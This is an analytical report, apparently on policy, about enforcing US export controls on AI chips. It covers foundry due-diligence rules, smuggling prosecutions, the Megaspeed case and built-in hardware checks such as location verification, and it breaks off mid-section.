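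BIS publishes a list of warning signs, which it calls red flags. For example, a customer may refuse to say what a product is for, turn down the installation and training that such buyers normally want, or order something that doesn't fit its business. A seller who notices a red flag must look into it and, if doubts remain, should hold the sale and ask BIS or apply for a licence. A seller who sees no red flags can generally rely on what the customer says, so the standard does much less to stop a customer who lies convincingly than to punish sellers who ignore warnings.

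A company can also be penalised for resales by its subsidiaries' distributors. BIS settled with Exyte, a German engineering company, because distributors of one of its Chinese subsidiaries had passed goods to a listed SMIC company in Beijing. The law firm Troutman notes that Exyte reported the matter itself, that the goods were not on the control list, and that the distributors were remote from the parent company. The penalty was still $1.5 million on sales of about $2.8 million. A fine that large gives manufacturers a reason to write resale conditions into their distributors' contracts and to check that the distributors comply.

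### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA check the product as well as the customer. When a researcher orders a genetic sequence, a careful company compares it with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins before making and shipping the molecule. If there is a match, a specialist examines it, and the company asks who the customer is, where they work and why they need the DNA. Some customers, such as vaccine laboratories, may have a good reason. The company then fills or refuses the order and keeps a record.

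The gene synthesis industry began screening largely on its own initiative. Leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, but firms that don't screen can charge less and deliver faster. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 providers had shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in a test approved by the FBI. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

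Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A 2024 US framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but left privately funded buyers free to buy from companies that did not. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required American companies to screen, though senators from both parties had introduced a bill to change that. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025, as part of a wider law on biotechnology.

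Companies that make DNA to order have an advantage over most exporters, because each order contains the design of the product. A chip factory also receives a design, so it might be hard to fool too.

### How Huawei's chips came out of TSMC's factories

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, then the leading Chinese AI processor, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since September 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that was not on the Entity List at the time.

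*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, cites Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation. He estimated the number of dies at nearly three million and thought they had most likely gone to Huawei. Huawei's newer 910C processor uses two such dies, so one deceived supplier may have given Huawei enough for almost 1.5 million processors, more than twice its planned output for 2026.

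Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Heim argued that TSMC should never have made the chip for a company headquartered in China, because the design was plainly for AI. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery and cooperated with the investigation. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. In a letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) put the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million, which would make the maximum fine about $1 billion. When he wrote in August 2026, almost two years after the discovery, a fine was still only a possibility.

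Since October 2023, BIS had told TSMC and other chip factories to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors still exceeded the legal performance limit. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes barred the factory from examining the design file, and even a factory that can read the file may struggle to work out how fast the finished chip will be. Chip factories also have no equivalent of the database of known pathogens that DNA companies can check sequences against.

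### Restricted until someone vouches for it

BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule, published on January 16, 2025. Under the rule, foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and the companies that package and test chips must presume that any logic chip made at the 16- or 14-nanometre level or below is a restricted AI chip for data centres. They need whatever licence an AI chip would need unless someone BIS trusts vouches for the design.

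The original rule offered three ways to do this.

| Who vouches | What they confirm | Who can use this route since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The designer, if BIS has approved it or it qualifies as "authorised" | The chip's true performance | Designers that meet BIS's conditions; none with a parent company in China |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside China and other embargoed countries | A low transistor count | Only designers outside the countries of concern and five added countries |
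| A packaging company that BIS has approved | A low transistor count | The same |

BIS began with 33 approved designers, among them Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and 24 approved packaging companies. It considers an applicant's compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country can't apply, because BIS thinks their governments could press them to give foundries false information.

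An authorised designer is a chip designer that BIS has not yet vetted and that comes from Taiwan or a friendly country. It gives the foundry details about itself and its chips, and the foundry sends these details to BIS every quarter with a vetting form. The form includes questions such as whether a freight company appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Every "yes" counts as a red flag until the foundry resolves it.

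This status was meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for full approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026, partly to give BIS more time for the paperwork. After that date, a designer keeps authorised status for only 180 days from its application. BIS estimated that the extension would add just 20 approved designers.

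The other two routes depend on a transistor count that a factory can verify. The count is the area of the die multiplied by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. A hypothetical die of 300 square millimetres, made on a process that fits 90 million transistors into each, has a count of 27 billion, which is below the basic limit of 30 billion. If the designer puts two such dies into one package, the count is 54 billion and the package is over the limit, so BIS wants information from whoever does the packaging. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

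The formula overstates the transistor count for a die with sparse areas, but it doesn't rely on the customer's honesty. It also made it easy for older technology to pass. A 16-nanometre process fits roughly 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, and lithography machines can't print a die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so a single die can hold only about 25 billion. Any designer of a one-die television chip could pass if a trusted company confirmed that the package contained only one die.

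BIS gave the reporting duties to foundries because few of them can make advanced chips, and those few serve far more designers and packagers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, acknowledges that the rule greatly reduces the scope for false descriptions. But it says harmless chips can also be blocked from export if nobody can provide the right attestation, and it questions whether BIS has the staff to process everything the foundries submit.

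For over a year it was also unclear whether the rule still applied, because the licence requirement behind it came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said it would not enforce. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China believed that TSMC and other foundries had complied anyway, but he warned BIS that a different reading could lead to another case like Sophgo's.

### The tightening of November 2026

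The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 kept the presumption and made it harder to rebut. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews, describes the change. If a designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, only the designer's own standing with BIS now helps rebut the presumption, however low the transistor count. The rule aims to stop Chinese owners from getting dies made in Taiwan or South Korea by setting up a design company in South-East Asia and keeping each die under the transistor limit.

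A Singaporean designer can still seek BIS's approval, but a Chinese one can't, so its foundry needs a licence for every affected chip. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says TSMC has therefore told its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, provided these use no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC now also checks a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including when the order comes through a subsidiary in Europe or the United States.

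The change seems to have ended access that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had to TSMC's 7-nanometre process. A source told Reuters that they had this access until the day the rule took effect, more than two years after the Huawei discovery, although Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

The rule also affects a lot of ordinary business. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, cites chips for phones, televisions and cars, many of which use 14- and 16-nanometre processes that are a decade old. According to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), which relays a report by Nikkei Asia, TSMC also held back some orders from designers outside China while it checked them. Like the pharmacies whose distributors now block routine orders, these customers are suffering the consequences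 of an earlier failure to check. The rule would be less disruptive if BIS could approve harmless designers quickly, but BIS had already needed an extra eight months to process applications from friendly countries.

### Could AI chips have a closed system?

Parts of an authorised-handler system already exist. A chip from an approved or authorised designer can move between private companies outside the embargoed countries for development, production or storage without a separate licence, as long as the recipient has no Chinese parent company. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule left this exception in place. In effect, the manufacturing stage has a list of trusted handlers, but the list no longer applies once the finished chip goes on sale.

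Volume should be a manageable obstacle to extending such a system to AI chips. The US drug system tracked some 11 billion opioid pills a year between 2006 and 2012. Factories make AI chips by the million, and each chip, unlike a pill, can carry a serial number. The trade is also concentrated, with Nvidia and AMD supplying most of the chips and a limited number of server makers and cloud companies buying most of them.

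Further down the supply chain, server makers sell through distributors and local dealers around the world, who may sell a single machine to a university one week and several hundred to a data centre the next. The DEA can inspect any drug wholesaler in the United States and revoke its registration, but BIS has no such power over a dealer in Kuala Lumpur. Chips also stay in circulation for years, whereas patients use up their pills, so a register of chip owners would grow with every year's sales and would have to cover resales too.

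The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which nearly every country has joined, applies drug controls across borders. Each government licenses its own drug traders, and an exporter needs a permit from the importing country's government before shipping. A similar system for chips would require countries such as Malaysia and Brazil to license their chip dealers and share the records. They might agree in return for easier access to chips. China would have little reason to join, but the other countries could run the system without it.

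A full closed system, in which every dealer and owner of an AI chip needs a licence, therefore looks impractical for now. A system that covered only large quantities could work. Chipmakers, server makers and data centres above a certain size would register, and nobody could sell a large order to an unregistered buyer. Small buyers would not need to register, just as patients do not under the drug system.

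That exemption would need monitoring, because many small purchases add up. CSIS raised this problem about the buyers' allowances in the AI Diffusion Rule. A company that has used up its allowance can buy through another that has not, and exporters generally can't see what happens to the chips after delivery. American states faced a similar problem with patients who collected prescriptions from several doctors, and responded with databases that show pharmacists what other pharmacies have dispensed.

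Chip sellers have nothing like that for their refusals. According to a statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 for possible export violations. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. A no-sell list binds only the company that keeps it. Unless Nvidia shares the name, a dealer with Nvidia servers in stock may have no way to know that Nvidia would refuse the customer.

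## Inspection after sale, and the evidence on diversion

Checks before a sale depend mostly on what the buyer says. After delivery, officials can compare that account with what is on the site and with the records of everyone who handled the goods in transit. This can expose a false account, but often only after the goods have gone.

### Visits, records and penalties

Inspectors start from the end-use statement, in which the buyer says who will use the goods, where and for what, and promises not to pass them on without permission. A dishonest buyer will sign one too, but the statement gives inspectors specific claims to check, and a false one helps prosecutors prove intent.

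BIS visits companies before it decides on a licence application (a pre-licence check) and after delivery (a post-shipment verification). In a pre-licence check, the officer wants to know whether the company exists and could plausibly use what it has ordered. For AI chips, electricity supply is a good test. A server with eight Nvidia H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a buyer of 10,000 chips needs 12.5 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 10,000 American homes use. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, BIS told companies in May 2025 to check that a data centre has enough power, cooling and space for the chips it claims to run.

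After delivery, the officer asks to see the goods and compares their serial numbers with the exporter's records. For a large shipment of chips, the officer can check a random sample. If a data centre has bought 10,000 chips and 5% are missing, an officer who asks to see 60, picked at random from the manufacturer's list, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 45%, and raising it to 95% takes a sample of about 300. A small team could therefore detect any large diversion quickly, if the officers choose the sample themselves and see the actual chips.

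An inspection only shows where the chips are on that day. The owner could move them a week later, and the inspector can't tell by looking at a server who has been using it over a network. Frequent visits are expensive, which is one attraction of chips that can confirm their own location.

BIS officers also have no right to enter a building abroad, so they need the host government's consent. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and has sometimes delayed them. Since October 2022, BIS has given governments 60 days to allow a visit. After that, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters must then get an extra signed statement before they ship anything to the company, and they cannot use most exemptions from licensing. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. BIS can penalize a company even when its government caused the delay, which gives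 companies that want American goods a reason to lobby for the visit.

Records are easier to get, because exporters and re-exporters must keep them for five years and hand them over on request. BIS can therefore trace much of a chip's route without leaving the United States. Morrison Foerster lists other sources of cases, including whistleblowers and cargo detained at ports. Once an investigation begins, a company may have to hand over documents and make staff available for interviews at short notice, and sometimes let investigators copy the data on its computers.

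BIS handles civil cases, and the Justice Department handles criminal ones, which require evidence that someone broke the rules knowingly or wilfully. The same company can face both. In July 2025 a leading American supplier of chip-design software agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures for exports to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. Companies may also have to accept probation, annual compliance reports and audits.

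### What the prosecutions show about scale

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) reported that U.S. prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. It valued the chips at "billions of dollars". Four of the main cases vary widely in size.

| Case | Charges announced | Scale alleged | People and outcome |
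|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | About $1 million in payments from one company in China, and further sums from others | Two Chinese nationals charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China | Two US citizens and two Chinese nationals charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Several people charged; one had pleaded guilty by the time of the announcement |
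| *United States v. Liaw* | March 2026, extended in December 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers | Two former employees of the server maker Super Micro and a third man charged |

The first two sums are payments and the last two are the value of goods, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, the Liaw case is more than fifteen times the size of Gatekeeper, and the other two together add little to the total. If smuggling in general looks like this, most of the chips move in a few very large schemes, and investigators lose more by missing one of those than they gain by catching dozens of small ones. The known total could also change suddenly. The three prosecutions of 2025 added up to less than $170 million, and the Liaw case, three months later, was many times larger.

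At an assumed price of $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. If those were H100s, they would have as much computing power as about 85,000 of Huawei's 910C processors. So if prosecutors are right about the scheme's size, its chips matched a sizeable fraction of Huawei's 2025 output in computing power. Kessler, the head of BIS, had put that output at 200,000 chips at most. The scheme still involved far fewer chips than the 879,000 that BIS itself licensed for China in six months.

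Prosecutions can only give a minimum figure for smuggling, because they leave out whatever investigators never found. Many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers seem to be using may sit in foreign data centres that rented them out legally, so counting all of them could overstate smuggling. An estimate has to separate the smuggled chips from the rented ones, and nobody can tell from a finished model which country its chips were in.

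Most of these cases also rest on allegations that no court has tested. The most conclusive result so far is the guilty plea in the Gatekeeper case, from a defendant who had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

The ALX case shows both the use and the limits of inspection. The company failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, and prosecutors cite the failure in their complaint. But its founders had set it up 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips involved, and according to the complaint, the exports continued for almost three years. A check before the first shipment might have stopped the exports.

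### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company on Nvidia's no-sell list, rents out computing power. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese games company and took its present name in March 2023. According to Bloomberg figures in Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026), its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Bloomberg later called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. US officials suspect that it helped Chinese companies get chips they were not allowed to have.

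Governments and company filings confirm much of the sequence:

- Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner in November 2023. The same month, a newly created Singaporean company called Swiftdata became its owner.
- The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. Singapore opened one in February 2025, into possible false declarations about the purchase of servers.
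- In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department afterwards took the lead in a criminal investigation.
- On November 23, 2026, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List: Megaspeed, Swiftdata, three subsidiaries in Malaysia, one in Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

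In listing the companies, BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were involved in diversion or would become involved, which is not a finding of guilt. Two days later, *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, noted that nobody had found Megaspeed to have broken the rules. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Much of the public discussion has confused two suspicions about Megaspeed. The first is that it sent restricted chips to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. The second is that it kept the chips in South-East Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, which the law allowed until November 2026. McQue (2026) describes the second in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

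The Alibaba connection fits renting chips abroad better than diverting them to China. A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia, and that such prepayments are common in the business. A customer who expected to receive the chips in China would have no obvious reason to rent them in Malaysia. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted any chips and that it will challenge the listing.

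A count of the hardware showing that Megaspeed's chips are still in its data centres would largely dispel the first suspicion. The company said on November 12 that it had hired an American law firm to inventory its processors and review its compliance. Since Megaspeed is paying for the review, the results would be more credible if Nvidia checked the serial numbers against its own sales records.

Prosecutors made the first suspicion much more concrete on December 8. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced that a grand jury had added Shuwei "Sam" Shao to the existing Liaw case for allegedly conspiring to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Ehsan (2026), in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*, reports that prosecutors claim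 Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated shipments to China. Prosecutors also allege that the buyers included a technology conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, and that the two former Super Micro employees deceived inspectors. The most serious count carries up to 20 years in prison.

The indictment charges three individuals. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. Super Micro says that it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Megaspeed was never its customer or an end user of its products. Ehsan points out that this response addresses only direct sales. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the investigation.

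The US government's handling of the case is also in dispute. The headline of Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) suggests that Nvidia got the investigation stopped. The underlying New York Times account, which relies on unnamed officials, is less clear-cut. According to the summary in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, Nvidia's general counsel wrote to the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Kessler. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. That could be an ordinary handover to criminal prosecutors, and the December indictment makes it harder to argue that the handover suppressed the case.

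The delay before the listing is harder to defend. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list that June, but BIS waited another 17 months to warn everyone else. Secrecy can't fully explain this, since Megaspeed already knew from the visit that it was under investigation. Singapore says it repeatedly asked the FBI and the Justice Department for help and received only "limited" assistance.

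The Megaspeed case became front-page news in the autumn of 2026, when newspapers reported that US officials suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence and that she had had an affair with Jensen Huang, who has since returned as Nvidia's chief executive (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). China denies that she is a spy. Singapore has investigated her over the possible false declarations but not for espionage, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. The spying claim rests on unnamed officials and a classified memo that the government has not released, and even if true, it would not show where the chips went.

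### A licence for five countries

BIS's rule of November 2026 responded to the general problem by moving a check to before shipment. It requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Before the rule, a Malaysian-owned company with no Chinese parent could generally buy the chips for ordinary use without a licence. If the company was a front, BIS had to find that out after the sale. Now the seller has to apply for a licence first, and officials can look into the buyer, visit the site and attach conditions before the chips ship. The rule also covers later sales between companies inside Malaysia, so a buyer that got its chips honestly can't resell them there without a licence.

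The exemption for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States spares BIS a lot of work on large American cloud companies, which have staff and assets within reach of American courts. It also gives those companies a commercial advantage, because a Japanese or Singaporean competitor that wants to build a data centre in Malaysia has to wait for permission.

However, an American address alone guarantees little. ALX was in California and Janford in Florida, and the men in the Gatekeeper case included the heads of technology companies in Virginia and New York. The exemption will therefore depend on whether BIS checks the shipment reports it requires in return, and whether it notices when a small, unfamiliar American company starts to report large shipments.

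*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, argues that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its list of countries and doesn't show that new licences would work better than stricter enforcement of the old rules. The first criticism is fair, although the public record supports part of the list. The defendants in the three prosecutions of 2025 allegedly named Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand as a destination or sent goods through them, and Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. There is little evidence for Indonesia beyond another Megaspeed subsidiary. Taiwan appears in the Gatekeeper case as a false destination but is not on the list.

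Brazil appears in none of these cases. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for its listing is a large TikTok data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. If so, BIS is probably concerned more about remote use by a company with Chinese origins than about smuggling. The same rule has a separate licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies, but that licence exempts the systems social media companies use to recommend content. Listing Brazil would let officials examine a shipment that the exemption might otherwise let through. This explanation is a guess, because BIS has not published its reasons.

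Singapore has more reason than the others to feel aggrieved, because its officers had joined BIS on the Megaspeed visit. A government spokesperson, quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026), said the country does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that Singapore did not want to be a conduit for evading US controls.

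BIS could answer that a licence requirement is not an accusation against the government concerned. But in the same rule it threatens to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by lowering their status in the export-control system, and it may also put the companies and people involved on the Entity List. These threats could make officials in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur reluctant to report what they find. American inspectors can't visit a data centre there without local help, so BIS has good reason to treat an honest report of smuggling as cooperation.

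### Can BIS enforce it?

The five-country licence adds to the work of BIS, which already struggles with its paperwork. BIS has to review each application and later check that the buyer kept to the conditions. If it lacks the staff, it will either approve applications with little scrutiny or delay honest buyers for months.

Morrison Foerster reports that Congress approved a 23% increase in the bureau's budget for the 2026 financial year, with several million dollars set aside for enforcement on semiconductors. The money is not secure, though. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes members of both parties protesting against a proposal to cut the budget. Investigators and officers abroad take time to recruit and train, so a budget that rises one year and falls the next pays for less enforcement than the same money spread evenly.

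The government has meanwhile relied more on punishment. The joint statement on Megaspeed says that monetary penalties in export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. It gives no totals, and the figure covers all exports, so it is weak evidence about chips. A few large settlements could also account for most of the increase. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed while fines have risen. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) likewise finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry.

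Larger fines make companies more careful, but a distributor can't comply with a new rule it doesn't understand. Small dealers, the companies BIS knows least about, are in the worst position because, unlike Nvidia, they can't afford lawyers to explain each change.

Neither fines nor arrests measure how well the controls work. A rise in prosecutions could mean that investigators have improved or that there is more smuggling to find. Visits to suspicious companies have the same problem, because BIS chooses companies where it already expects violations.

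Visits to randomly chosen buyers would give a better measure. If BIS visited 200 randomly chosen data centres and found chips missing from ten, it could estimate that about 5% of all such sites had lost chips, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 9%. Because a few large schemes may account for most of the smuggling, BIS should visit every very large buyer and sample only the rest. If it repeated the visits each year and published the results, Congress could see whether the five-country licence had reduced diversion or merely moved it to a sixth country.

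## Controls built into the product

An inspector can confirm a machine's location only on the day of the visit, so some manufacturers build a location check into the product, where it works every day and moves with the machine. But because the owner has possession of the machine, they have plenty of time to look for a way around the check.

### Machine tools that stop when moved

Officials set conditions on how machine tools operated before compliance checks could be automated. According to CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls*, some BIS licences allowed a tool to run only in certain circumstances, and some buyers had to print a record of the machine's activity for BIS to review.

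Japanese makers such as DMG Mori and Yamazaki Mazak now fit many of their machines with relocation sensors. If the sensor detects that someone has moved the machine, the controller stops it from running. The owner then has to ask the maker to unlock it, and the maker first checks where the machine is and who has it. CSIS also describes tracking devices that let companies see whether their products are running in Iran and shut them down.

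There are no good public figures on how many illegal transfers these sensors have stopped. They do not stop a buyer who misuses a machine without moving it, or a seller who lies from the start. A sensor would not have prevented the Toshiba Machine sale, for example, because the company itself sent the machines to the Leningrad shipyard. An honest workshop that buys a second-hand machine may also find it locked and have to wait for the maker's engineer.

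### Navigation receivers with a speed limit

A satellite-navigation receiver small enough for a phone could also guide a missile. Makers of civilian receivers therefore program them to stop giving a position above a certain speed or altitude. This needs no extra sensor, since a receiver already calculates its speed and altitude. The traditional limits, which engineers still call the CoCom limits, are 1,000 knots (about 1,850 km/h) and 18 km. The Missile Technology Control Regime now sets the speed limit at 600 metres a second, or 2,160 km/h. Satellite builders can get unrestricted receivers under licence.

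Some makers cut the signal when a receiver passes either the speed or the altitude limit, rather than only when it passes both, so amateur weather balloons, which fly high but slowly, can lose their position. A competent engineer can build a receiver with no limits from a radio and open-source software, and so can a state that can make ballistic missiles. The limits also don't stop slow weapons. The Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia has launched at Ukraine by the thousand fly at about 185 km/h, a tenth of the traditional speed limit.

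### Copiers that recognise money

Many banknotes carry a pattern of five small rings. A colour copier that detects the pattern will not make a usable copy. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out the pattern in 2002 by experimenting with a copier. Image software such as Photoshop uses a different detector, which a group of central banks supplies to software companies without publishing how it works.

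The detectors need no network connection and keep no record of the user, which probably helps explain why most people have never heard of them. They stop an office worker who tries to copy a banknote on impulse, but a determined forger can use an open-source image editor that has no detector. In 2013 about 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States came from inkjet or laser printers, up from less than 1% in the mid-1990s, though nobody knows how much higher the figure would have been without the detectors.

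### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied bases. The locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions allow only a few wrong attempts before they disable the weapon. Designers put the lock deep inside the weapon, so a thief who tried to bypass it would probably ruin the bomb.

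Nobody has ever set off an American nuclear weapon without authority, though armed guards are a large part of the reason. Users can also undermine a lock that slows them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

A lock on an AI chip would be much less secure than one on a nuclear weapon. The army that holds the weapon wants the lock to work, and a thief might have only hours before soldiers arrived. A company that has smuggled in 10,000 chips wants to break the lock and has years to study it, and it can destroy a few hundred chips in the attempt and still have most of them.

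### Printers that refuse gun parts

In early 2026, legislators in several American states were considering bills to make 3D printers block the printing of firearms. California's A.B. 2047 would require printers to use algorithms that detect gun designs, and would make it illegal to knowingly disable the blocking technology (Tuccille, 2026, *Politicians Consider Soviet-Style Controls on 3D Printers*).

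Michael Weinberg, a specialist in technology law at New York University whom Tuccille quotes, expects such algorithms to miss many gun parts and block many harmless ones. Gun parts are harder to recognise than banknotes, which central banks print with a mark for copiers to detect. Gun parts have no such mark, and their designers can change a part's shape to avoid detection. Some designs combine printed parts with ordinary hardware, so the printed parts may look no more suspicious than a tube or a bracket.

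Weinberg also says that workarounds would be easy to develop and share. Many desktop printers run open-source software that the owner can replace. A DNA company can hold a suspicious order while a specialist reviews it, but a home printer has no such second check. A mandate might still stop a curious teenager, as the copier does, but it would also cause errors for people printing ordinary parts such as brackets.

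Tuccille compares the bills to the Soviet Union's controls on photocopiers, which officials admitted in 1989 they no longer had the resources to enforce. The comparison is weak because the Soviet state was trying to control ideas and had to monitor every copy, while the bills would leave the checking to software.

### Finding a chip by its response time

The most developed proposal for AI chips is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

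The real distance is shorter than 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the figure to 1,000 km. Cable detours and the response times of the chip and the network equipment reduce it further. The table shows the limits for a server in Singapore.

| Round trip (milliseconds) | Limit at the speed of light | Limit in fibre | Where the chip could be, at the speed of light |
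|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 km | 30 km | Singapore, or just across the border in Malaysia |
| 2 | 300 km | 200 km | Southern Malaysia or nearby parts of Indonesia as well |
| 10 | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | As far as Jakarta or Bangkok |
| 20 | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | As far as Hong Kong or Guangzhou |

The southern tip of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be on Hainan or in mainland China, because a signal couldn't make the round trip in that time. A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer.

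Checking a chip's location by timing its reply depends as much on a secret key as on the timing. If no key were required, a smuggler could use a cheap computer in Malaysia to reply for a chip in Shenzhen. If the key is locked inside the chip, the request has to travel to Shenzhen and back, and the delay shows that the chip isn't in Malaysia. But a laboratory that managed to extract the key could let the computer in Malaysia reply for the chip again.

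Researchers at Georgetown University put the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Every tenth of a millisecond of unexplained delay adds 15 km to the possible distance, so the method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It is still precise enough for a regulator worried about chips leaving Malaysia for China. But it wouldn't help against a Malaysian data centre that rents its chips to a forbidden customer, because it can't show who is using them.

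### Metering, expiring licences and slower links

A chip could also report how much work it has done. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. A regulator could compare the totals from these counters with the training runs a developer has declared, although the totals would not show whether a model was dangerous.

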